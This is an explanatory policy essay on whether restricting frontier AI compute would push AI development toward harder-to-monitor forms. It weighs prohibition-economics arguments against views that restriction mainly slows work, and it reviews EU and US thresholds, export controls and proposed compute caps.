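# Would restricting frontier AI compute push development toward harder-to-monitor forms?

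## What is being restricted, and what would count as harder to monitor

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. For the most capable systems, nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and governments have begun to regulate AI through those chips. The United States denies China the most advanced chips, while the European Union and several US states attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Some researchers and campaigners want an outright cap on the largest training runs. Critics of these measures compare them to bans on alcohol and drugs, which, on one well-known account, moved the trade toward stronger products and better-hidden sellers. They expect restrictions to make AI work harder for governments to monitor in the same way.

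### Counting a training run

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software runs text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The computing this takes is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The totals are so large that regulators write them as powers of ten, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much computing as a run of 10^25.

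One of the two ways to calculate the figure is from the size of the model and its training data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^25 FLOP.

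The other way to estimate a training run's compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) takes 990 trillion operations per second as the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that developers get 30% of it. At that rate, a single chip would need more than a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 chips, the size of a supercomputer Amazon had recently announced, would need about twenty days and draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. An inspector who can see either the model's specifications or the site's records can therefore check the number a developer declares.

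Using the same inputs and the paper's rental rate of about $5.60 per chip per hour, a run the size of GPT-4's (an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP) costs roughly $100 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $500 million. These figures are consistent with the European Commission's estimate of tens of millions for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Prices per operation fall from year to year, but runs on this scale have so far been limited to large companies and states.

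### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for regulating AI through compute, though they credit an earlier version to a 2018 paper by T. Hwang. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them easier to govern.

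AI chips are detectable, at least in bulk. A large AI site can cover several football fields, use as much power as tens of thousands of US homes, and need permits and a grid connection before it opens. The paper cites an estimate that there were only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Access is also easy to withhold, since whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Chips have known speeds, so an inspector who counts them can calculate what a site could train.

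Fourth, AI chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre AI chips at the time of the paper, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, knew how to build. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect who gets chips.

All this lets a regulator see less than it might seem. A satellite image can show a data centre, but most large data centres host ordinary computing, and only the operator knows which customer is running what. Some data centres could also be built underground or inside other industrial buildings, at extra cost. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted cloud companies, which rent chips to most developers, to identify their largest customers and report very large jobs. Monitoring through compute relies on both physical observation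 and reporting, and a developer can try to evade either.

### Three kinds of restriction

The word "restriction" covers three quite different rules, and they push developers in different directions.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The lowest one that matters for advanced models is in the EU's AI Act. Under the consolidated text of July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks to the wider public, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the site that holds it. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.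 The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold but matches the most advanced ones, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

The EU revised the Act in 2026 but did not change the 10^25 figure. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and their enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

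American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and states then adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a state department must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

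New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law. It is uncertain how long the state rules will last, because a draft bill in Congress would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

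A developer can legally cross a threshold, but it must then run tests and file documents and reports. These cost little compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company whose run would land slightly over the threshold may well shrink it to stay under, or look for kinds of computing that the law does not count. But a company at the frontier has little reason to give up capability, and even less to hide its work, just to avoid filing a safety framework.

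An export control denies chips, or the use of them, to named countries or buyers. The United States has applied such controls to China since 2022, and a rule of November 2026 extends them to some of the chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Sastry and colleagues point out that these controls fall on whole countries and organisations because governments cannot reliably see how exported chips are used. A Chinese laboratory therefore cannot escape the controls by reporting its work, however harmless the project. It can use its existing chips more efficiently, buy Chinese or smuggled ones, or rent capacity abroad. Developers elsewhere do not face this pressure and continue to buy chips and build large sites openly.

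A compute cap would forbid training runs or computing sites above a set size. No government has adopted one, though campaigners have drafted an international version. Sastry and colleagues sketched how hardware might enforce a cap. Manufacturers would build chips that exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could link enough of them for a very large run. In a more drastic design, the chips would start a large job only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

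A cap would bind even the richest developers, who could not get around it by hiring compliance staff. Anyone who wanted a more capable model than the cap allowed would have to get the extra capability from something other than declared compute. Of the three restrictions, a cap is the closest to Prohibition, because it alone outlaws an activity for everybody. Export controls resemble a ban for the country they target. Thresholds hardly resemble one, so evidence about drug bans is less relevant to them.

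### What a regulator could lose sight of

"Harder to monitor" here refers to the development of a model, not to supervising what the finished model writes or does. A regulator monitoring development wants to know who is training a model, where, and with how much compute, and how capable the result is likely to be. Critics fear three shifts, each of which would hide a different part of this information.

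Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. When it rises, the site stays as visible as before and the declared FLOP can still be accurate, but the regulator can no longer judge how dangerous a model is from the compute used to train it. A model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train might take 10^25 a few years later, and then 10^24, which is below every threshold now in force for advanced models.

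That link was never tight for specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute behind GPT-4-class models. Partly for this reason, the 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences. For general-purpose models, Sastry and colleagues distinguish the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, which falls every year, from the compute needed to reach the frontier, which rises as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Efficiency gains may therefore let many small developers reach last year's capabilities unnoticed, while the leaders still need enormous, conspicuous data centres.

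Distributed training means training one model on chips at several separate sites that exchange updates over a network. It hides where the run takes place and, from outsiders, how much compute it uses in total. Ten medium-sized data centres look like ten ordinary businesses, and nothing about any one of them shows that it is handling a tenth of a very large run. Whether splitting a run also frees the developer from reporting it depends on how the law is written. The European threshold counts cumulative training compute wherever it happens, so a developer who splits a run must still notify the Commission, which loses only an independent way of catching a developer who doesn't. The 2023 US order also had a reporting rule for large clusters, which applied only to chips in a single data centre with a combined speed above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. Splitting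 such a cluster across smaller sites would have removed the duty to report it under that rule.

A covert developer is a company, group or state that builds AI while hiding the work, or the source of its compute, from the regulator. The regulator may not know who is involved, but the concealment can be partial. A laboratory that trains on smuggled chips and then publishes its model has hidden its supply chain from American customs officials, but everyone knows the laboratory exists and can test the model. A secret military programme might hide everything. That is far worse for a regulator worried about accidents or misuse, so it would be a mistake to count the two cases together as "evasion".

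The shifts can also combine. An efficient method makes a training run small enough to spread over a few small sites, which are easier to hide.

The prohibition hypothesis is that when governments restrict large, visible AI training, developers conceal their work, move it to scattered sites, and use methods that get more capability per FLOP. Authorities would then know less about dangerous AI development than they would without the restrictions.

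### Four questions for each case

A loose resemblance between alcohol, narcotics, weapons and chips proves little, but we can ask the same four questions about each.

1. Did the form change after the rule? This needs a measurement from before and after: the strength of the drink or drug, the design of the weapon, the capability per FLOP of the model, the number of sites in a run. A story about one ingenious smuggler does not show that the typical product changed.

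2. Did the rule cause the change? For AI this may be the hardest of the four. Algorithms were improving quickly before any government restricted compute, because a developer who halves the compute a model needs can train a better one for the same money. Sastry and colleagues thought that scrutiny above a threshold could add to this incentive, and remarked that it was "already very strong". Better efficiency in a restricted country is therefore weak evidence by itself. It would count for more if restricted developers had improved faster than unrestricted ones, or had turned to methods that nobody with plentiful chips bothers to use.

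3. Is the new form harder to detect? Stronger and better hidden are separate properties. A more efficient algorithm that runs on the same cluster leaves the building, the power bill and the chip count where they were. A bottle of spirits is easier to conceal than the same alcohol as beer, and supporters of the hypothesis need something similar to hold for AI, such as a capable model that someone trained on a site too small to notice.

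4. Was the total still lower than it would have been without the rule? Suppose that with no cap developers would carry out ten very large training runs a year in plain view, and that under a cap they carry out three in secret. All of the remaining work is now hidden, and there is 70% less of it. A government that mainly fears a general race toward more powerful systems might accept that exchange. One that fears what a single reckless developer could do with a single run might prefer the ten it can see.

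## The case that restriction drives AI work out of sight

The expectation that restrictions will make AI development harder to see draws on price theory. In their 1964 textbook *University Economics*, Armen Alchian and William Allen argued that when the same fixed cost is added to each item of a better and a worse version of a product, buyers shift toward the better version. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. In the 1980s the economist Mark Thornton applied it to illegal drugs, treating strength as quality, and critics of AI regulation have since made a similar argument about compute.

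### Why a fixed cost favours the strong version

Let pH be the price of the strong version and pL the lower price of the weak one. Smuggling adds the same cost t to each unit of either. The price ratio falls from pH/pL to (pH + t)/(pL + t), because t is a larger percentage increase on the cheaper version.

Suppose a bottle of weak drink costs $1 and a bottle of spirits, with four times as much alcohol, costs $4. A drinker pays $1 per measure of alcohol either way. If alcohol is then banned and getting any bottle past the police adds $5 to its price, the bottles cost $6 and $9. A measure of alcohol now costs $6 in the weak drink and $2.25 in the spirits. Both cost more than before, but spirits have become the much cheaper way to buy alcohol.

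Thornton argued in a 1991 Cato Institute paper that the largest cost of selling an illegal product is avoiding detection, and that this cost is highest for bulky goods. He reported that beer prices rose much faster than whiskey prices under Prohibition. In Mises Wire's *Want to Make Drugs Less Lethal?* he recalled working out the idea for a graduate class in the mid-1980s. Richard Cowan then named it the "Iron Law of Prohibition" in a 1986 *National Review* article about crack cocaine, and summarized it as "the harder the enforcement, the harder the drugs".

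A change in relative prices does not settle what people buy. John Gould and Joel Segall pointed out in 1968 that once buyers can also spend their money on other things, the effect no longer follows from the law of demand alone. Borcherding and Silberberg, in *Shipping the Good Apples Out* (1978), accepted the objection and worked out when the effect should still hold. If xH and xL are the quantities bought, the ratio between them changes with t as follows:

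d(xH/xL)/dt = (xH/xL) × [(eHH − eLH)(1/pH − 1/pL) + (eLO − eHO)/pL]

Each e is an elasticity, the percentage change in demand for the first good named when the price of the second rises by 1%. O stands for all other goods, and the prices include any charge already in place. In the first product, eHH is negative because people buy less of the strong version when its price rises, and eLH is positive because some of them switch to the weak one, so eHH − eLH is negative. The strong version costs more, so 1/pH − 1/pL is also negative. Multiplying the two differences gives a positive number, which is the shift toward the strong version.

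The sign of the last term depends on whether other goods compete more with the strong version or with the weak one. For two grades of apple the difference should be tiny, and the closer the substitutes, the more the first term dominates. Borcherding and Silberberg also held the buyer's real income constant, but a ban that makes people poorer might lead them to buy cheaper products, or none.

### Two conditions

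Restriction favors stronger products only if the added cost depends on bulk rather than strength. If the police fined sellers five times the price of each bottle instead of a flat $5, the bottles would cost $6 and $24. Spirits would still cost four times as much, so nobody would have a new reason to prefer them. If penalties rose faster than the price, sellers would do better to weaken the product. Hummels and Skiba (2003), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, derived this result for trade costs in general and tested it on the 1994 imports of six countries, in more than 5,000 product categories. A doubling of shipping costs, which depend more on the item than on its price, was associated with an 80% to 141% rise in the average price of goods before shipping, which suggests that exporters were sending better ones. Higher tariffs, which are a percentage of the price, were associated with lower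 average prices. *A Test of the Alchian-Allen Conjecture with Transaction-level Trade Data* found the same pattern in Kosovo's imports.

So the effect does occur in legal trade, and its direction depends on how the charge works. This matters for designing restrictions because a government has some choice over what it penalises.

Buyers also have to accept the strong version. A drinker who wants a cold beer on a hot afternoon may not want a shot of whiskey instead. Where the two are poor substitutes, a ban can shrink the trade without much changing the mix of weak and strong drinks.

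Even where both conditions hold, the theorem concerns only the mix of products sold. Every price in the example rose, so total consumption could fall a lot even as the remaining sales shifted to spirits.

### From bottles to FLOP

In AI, potency roughly corresponds to capability per FLOP, and bulk to compute, since chips, buildings and electricity make a project expensive and conspicuous. Suppose a training run needs $100 million of compute, and researchers believe they could find an algorithm that reaches the same capability with half as much, saving $50 million. If a restriction doubles the price of compute, the original run costs $200 million and the algorithm saves $100 million. If the research costs $70 million, a sensible developer would fund it only after the restriction.

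This fits Alchian and Allen's scheme quite well. When the cost of the research is spread over the smaller run, each FLOP costs 2.4 times as much as an ordinary one but does only twice the work, so the research isn't worth funding. After the restriction, each FLOP costs only 1.7 times as much, which makes it worthwhile. The substitution condition also looks easier to meet than it was for alcohol, because few people who use a model care how many operations went into training it.

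The example assumes that the developer still wants the same run after the price of compute doubles. If the company instead buys half as many FLOP, its compute bill stays at $100 million, and halving that bill saves $50 million, the same as before the restriction. The restriction therefore adds to the incentive to find a better algorithm only to the extent that developers don't cut back. The example also assumes that money spent on research will find the algorithm, although testing ideas takes compute too.

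An algorithm also differs from whiskey in that a developer pays to discover it once, and anyone who learns it can then use it for free. This supports the critics' argument, because a discovery made under a restriction would outlast the restriction and spread to developers it never covered. But unrestricted companies also have a strong financial reason to look for such discoveries. A company that spends $1 billion on compute would save $500 million if the discovery halved the compute it needed.

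The weakest step in the argument is the one from efficiency to concealment. A developer with a better algorithm could use it to shrink its site, but could just as well keep the site and train a more capable model there, in plain view. Developers would need another reason to prefer a small site. A compute cap would give them one, because inspectors would target sites for their size.

### Hidden laboratories and idle hardware

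The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave the fullest early version of the argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for a public debate on whether governments should halt the development of more powerful AI. Belrose argued against a moratorium on AI research, which is broader than a compute cap, but most of the predicted evasions would also apply to a cap.

Belrose argued that governments would probably not adopt the pause advocates want, which would bind every country able to build advanced AI. Some countries would stay out, since each would gain a great deal by doing so or by signing and cheating. Researchers in the countries that paused could then set up illegal laboratories and rent training hardware over the internet from countries that had not. These laboratories would presumably care less about safety than legal ones. The researchers who cared least about safety could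 also work remotely for foreign laboratories.

Belrose predicted that legal laboratories would meanwhile look for loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model. They might, for instance, build one with fewer parameters (weights) than GPT-4 and use them more efficiently. This prediction comes closest to the iron law, since the rule itself would push developers to get more capability from a smaller, less noticeable model. Belrose also expected enforcement to get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

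Belrose's remaining argument is that AI capabilities might jump when a pause ends. AI improves through better software and better chips, and most pause proposals at the time left chip development alone. By the figure Belrose used, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much compute after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the extra compute immediately, and capabilities might advance too quickly for anyone to test each new system before the next one arrived. People who discuss AI policy call such a stockpile of unused hardware a "hardware overhang". Ending the pause gradually would soften the jump, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this, and thought that even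 then progress would be faster than if there had been no pause.

A reader commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that nobody was proposing to pause and then remove every limit at once, and that Belrose had assumed, without argument, that international control was impossible. The first objection describes the proposals fairly, but the risk remains because governments sometimes drop policies abruptly. Belrose did give reasons to doubt an international agreement, chiefly the military value of advanced AI. These are reasons to expect cheating, but they don't show that inspectors would miss it.

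The overhang argument needs some adjustment for compute restrictions. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* defines overhang generally as a technology standing still, because of a regulation or a war for example, while its inputs keep improving. A ban on training alone lets chips accumulate, but if a restriction also limits the supply of chips, less hardware accumulates and the input that keeps improving would be algorithms. Algorithms are harder for a government to count than chips, so this overhang would be partly hidden until someone used it.

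Belrose conceded that at least some of these predictions were probably wrong. According to a note added to the essay, the case has two independent parts. Belrose thinks that a global pause that achieved its aims is unlikely ever to happen, and that it would be harmful if it did, because the powers needed to enforce it could lead to permanent worldwide tyranny. Evidence that a cap could be enforced would therefore answer only the first part.

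In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a pause could drive AI work underground, or move it to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could shift work from civilian companies to the military, where an ordinary regulator would see very little. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is still to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, but he cautioned that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin argued that no single jurisdiction can hold back frontier development, because the knowledge is published and the compute is for sale.

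### The drug war as a model for AI

Some online discussions of AI risk explicitly compare restricting compute to prohibiting drugs. One participant took the comparison from Michael Pollan's *The Botany of Desire*, a book about cultivated plants. According to the participant, Pollan says that prohibition sped up the breeding of very strong cannabis by rewarding growers for more effect per unit of weight and volume. By analogy, the AI industry has been slow to develop some software improvements because its leaders can buy more chips instead. If restrictions take the chips away, those leaders or somebody else will develop the software.

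The same commenter considered the more hopeful comparison with nuclear weapons, where controls have partly worked, but thought AI was closer to drugs. Governments can find a company with a huge number of chips about as easily as they can find a large pharmaceutical firm. They would have much more trouble finding small groups around the world that build better software on top of an already released model, since this would require no large training run. If one of these groups succeeded, nobody could have predicted which one or by what method.

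That argument depends on how much a small group can improve a released model. In the cannabis case, a grower with a few plants can breed a stronger one, but that doesn't show whether a few programmers can turn a modest model into one that rivals the frontier. The answer may change as released models improve.

Some of the strongest supporters of a ban agree that restricting compute would push AI development toward forms that are harder to monitor, but unlike others who make this argument, they think governments should restrict those forms too. If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book that calls for stopping the development of superintelligence, warns that measures to prevent it would become onerous and would fail sooner if powerful AI could ever be trained on ordinary consumer hardware. It therefore proposes restricting research into more efficient algorithms as well. It also concedes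 that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might start an underground network to share results.

### Thresholds and split training runs

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, applied the argument to the milder rules that governments have adopted. His *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, begins with a dilemma. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually catches start-ups and other small developers, so lawmakers have to raise it. But algorithms also improve, and a higher threshold lets through small models as capable as the large ones it was meant to catch. Ball's example was GPT-4, released in March 2023, which he said had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

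Ball then discussed training split among several data centres. California's SB 1047, which the governor had just vetoed, would have required data centres to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and the federal government was considering a similar rule. Ball argued that any such limit gives "precise instructions" to whoever wants to avoid the check. The customer can split the run into three or four parts, or many more, and keep each one below the limit at a separate site.

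Splitting a training run across sites or customer accounts gets around a rule that applies to each site or account separately, but not one based on the run's total compute, such as the European threshold.

Ball did not know whether developers could split a run among data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip, how many sites they could use, or how far apart the sites could be. He also did not expect OpenAI or its main rivals to hide their compute this way, and was thinking of some other developer. A few weeks later a start-up, Prime Intellect, released a model with 10 billion parameters that it had trained with chips pooled from several countries. Import AI (2024), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, pointed out that much AI policy assumes compute will stay in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also describes the trend as a possible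 challenge to regulation through compute, but concludes that export controls remain relevant.

Ball's essay listed nearly everyone as gaining from decentralised training, including large companies short of electricity in any one place, start-ups that could share chips, and universities with a few hundred chips each. Export controls gave Chinese developers an additional reason to want it. If so many people want the technique for ordinary reasons, its spread is weak evidence for the prohibition hypothesis.

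Ball's drug comparison was about more than thresholds. He thought governments should treat AI as a discovery about the world, which they do not control by default. If they act as if they control it, he thought the likely result would be a "War on Drugs"-style dynamic in which "policymakers end up driving much of AI development into the dark". He offered this as a general lesson of public policy and gave no mechanism beyond the ones above.

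He later co-wrote a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) that proposed regulating the largest developers as organisations, instead of relying on the properties of each model. The rules could cover a company based on its total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. Splitting a training run would not help a company escape such a test, and a cheaper algorithm would help only if the company spent less overall. A developer could still avoid the rules by hiding its spending.

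### Scarcity as a spur to innovation

A version of this argument about export controls appeared after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that it said it had trained with far less compute than leading American ones. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) argues that "Scarcity fosters innovation". On this view, engineers with nearly unlimited chips feel little pressure to economise, while Chinese engineers look for efficient methods because they know they cannot win by adding more hardware. Once China can also make leading chips of its own, the argument continues, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods.

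The commentary also named two older weaknesses in the controls. A black market supplies restricted chips, and a company can use chips in another country without owning them. Both are the beginnings of the hidden trade one would expect from the comparison with drugs.

Brookings said its claim about efficiency depended on DeepSeek's figures being accurate, and noted a so far unsubstantiated suggestion that the company had used more compute than it disclosed. It also listed Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among its donors and stated that donations do not influence its findings. Its argument was about who would lead in AI, and it offers mixed evidence about monitoring. DeepSeek may have become more efficient because of the controls, but unlike a drug producer, it described its methods in a technical paper and released its models for anyone to examine.

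### What the view predicts

If scarcity drives efficiency, developers under export controls should raise capability per FLOP faster than they did before the controls tightened, and faster than similarly skilled developers with unrestricted access to chips. Equal rates of improvement would count against the view, as would evidence that most of the important savings came from companies with plenty of chips. Cowan tied drug potency to the intensity of enforcement, so the difference should also grow when governments tighten the rules and shrink when they relax them. Developers would then keep the algorithms they already had, but the pace of new discoveries in the restricted country should drop back toward the pace elsewhere.

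Ball's argument implies that developers will split their training runs mainly where a rule counts compute site by site, and will train an unusual number of models just below the legal threshold. If most of the companies that split their runs still declare them, and split them to get enough electricity, then restriction is not the main cause of the splitting.

If Belrose's argument is right, a growing share of the most capable models should come from developers the authorities had not known about, or from compute they could not trace. A smuggled chip in a famous laboratory is weak evidence for this. The prediction is also the hardest to test, because a perfectly hidden laboratory leaves nothing to find. To make it falsifiable, its supporters would have to say how long they think a serious project could avoid informers, customs seizures and the attention that comes with releasing a product.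 If only small or outdated projects came to light after years of strict controls, we should be less confident in the prediction.

All these effects should be strongest under a cap, weaker under export controls, and barely detectable under a threshold. A clear shift toward efficient or scattered training would prove that governments were worse informed only if the authorities also missed more dangerous work than they would have without the rule.

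## Two other views, that restriction mainly slows AI work and that the design of the rule decides

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, think restricting compute mainly slows AI work. A week after Brookings argued that scarcity had made DeepSeek more efficient, they published a reply agreeing that the export controls had leaked and concluding that the United States should tighten them. Other researchers agree with the critics that developers will look for ways around a limit, but think governments can foresee most of these and write rules to cover them.

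### Scarcity as a brake

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that developers look for efficient methods at any budget, because they can use whatever they save on one training run for the next. By RAND's figures, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months for twelve years, roughly ten of them before the United States restricted any AI chips.

A shortage of compute also reduces the research that finds efficient methods. Lin and Heim compared training a model to a chemical experiment. A company with more compute can try more mixtures before it settles on a formula. It can also serve more users and have its models generate more training data. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. He had an interest in seeing it lifted, but he was also in a good position to know what limited the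 company.

DeepSeek's chip shortage was also less severe than usually described. The company had acquired 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began, and it said it had trained V3, the model that started the argument, on H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed. DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence for either side, since critics cannot attribute its methods largely to the controls, and RAND could not yet point to much damage from the controls.

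Lin and Heim added that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, ahead of companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips. This refutes only a strong form of the scarcity argument. A start-up might get more out of each FLOP than Google does and still trail far behind because it has much less compute.

RAND's halving time gives a rough estimate of how much faster algorithms would have to improve to offset a restriction. Suppose a rule leaves a developer with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. If its algorithms improve at the usual pace, it needs about 27 months to make up for the lost compute, and by then it would have been ten times further ahead without the rule. To close the gap in those 27 months, it would have to double its pace, halving its compute needs every four months. Scarcity could therefore make a developer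 improve its algorithms noticeably faster and still leave it behind where it would have been without the rule.

RAND acknowledged that some of the trade was hidden. Like Brookings, it pointed to smuggling and to chips in other countries, and it added the hundreds of thousands of restricted chip components that TSMC had made for the Chinese company Huawei. Lin and Heim thought a better-funded enforcement agency could close these gaps. These examples alone don't show how much more compute Chinese developers would have had without the controls.

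### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Heim had already studied what happens as efficient methods spread. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) looked at how much performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute, which rises when chips get cheaper or algorithms get better. They separated two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead again.

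Suppose that training a model with capability X takes 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms, and that three developers have compute budgets of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. Algorithms then become ten times more efficient, and later ten times more efficient again. The table shows the equivalent of each budget in FLOP at the original efficiency.

| Developer | At the start | After one tenfold gain | After two |
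|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 10^26 (reaches X) | 10^27 | 10^28 |
| Mid-sized company | 10^25 | 10^26 (reaches X) | 10^27 |
| Research group | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 (reaches X) |

By the end, all three have X, and the research group reached it with a training run too small to meet any current threshold for advanced models. The leading company is still a hundred times ahead of the group, and its site is as large and visible as before.

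A government worried mainly about the most capable models could therefore keep watching the biggest sites. If weaker models are dangerous too, the leader's advantage helps only where a better model can defend against a worse one. Pilz and colleagues doubted that this would always be possible. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model.

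Heim and Pilz summarized the same work in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. They called the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to others a "critical period". They wrote that governments could use this period to prepare defences, and might "buy time" by limiting irresponsible developers' access to compute. Under the slowing view, restriction achieves only a delay. In the table, for example, a rule that cut the mid-sized company's compute to a tenth would put the company level with the research group, so the company would reach X one step later.

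The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns the same algorithms, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that the largest companies have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, which would widen their lead. But if the leader publishes its model's weights, everyone gets that model's capabilities immediately, without a training run. Followers also catch up on tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved accuracy little since then.

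### An agreement that expects evasion

If algorithms keep improving, developers can build increasingly capable AI within a fixed compute limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with this problem in mind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. The drafters concede that the political will for this does not exist.

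The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to read the code and approve the run on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The drafters set the ban this low because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model, and they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

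A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they might stop large modifications. Without this limit, a developer could start from a released model and skip most of the computing that the ban was meant to prevent.

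The treaty also covers small groups of chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a declared site and register it, updating the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The drafters calculate that a cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A developer who wanted to break the ban with unregistered chips would therefore have to wait years or join several clusters together.

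The register is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues thought that sites with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, were unsure about sites with 1,000, and expected sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, similarly concluded that hidden sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The limit of 16 is more than 600 times lower. At that size, inspectors would depend on sales records, honest declarations and informers.

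Finally, the treaty would ban or supervise research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general capabilities. The drafters described restrictions on research as "normally a bad idea" but saw no way to avoid them. They used an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit on unregistered chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to keep covering the same models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates as high as a factor of sixty a year, which would require the limit to fall to one chip in eight months.

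Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own. Another discovery like that, or a method of building AI that needs far fewer chips than deep learning, could undermine the treaty with little warning.

The draft thus forbids most of the substitutes that critics expect a compute cap to encourage. But to enforce it, governments would have to monitor ideas as well as hardware.

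### Low limits and high ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an even lower limit. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they suggest letting individuals own about eight unmonitored H100s. They would rather set the limit too low than too high, because they think "everyone dies" if it is too high, whereas if it is too low, a few people lose the chance to work on interesting projects with chips worth at least $270,000.

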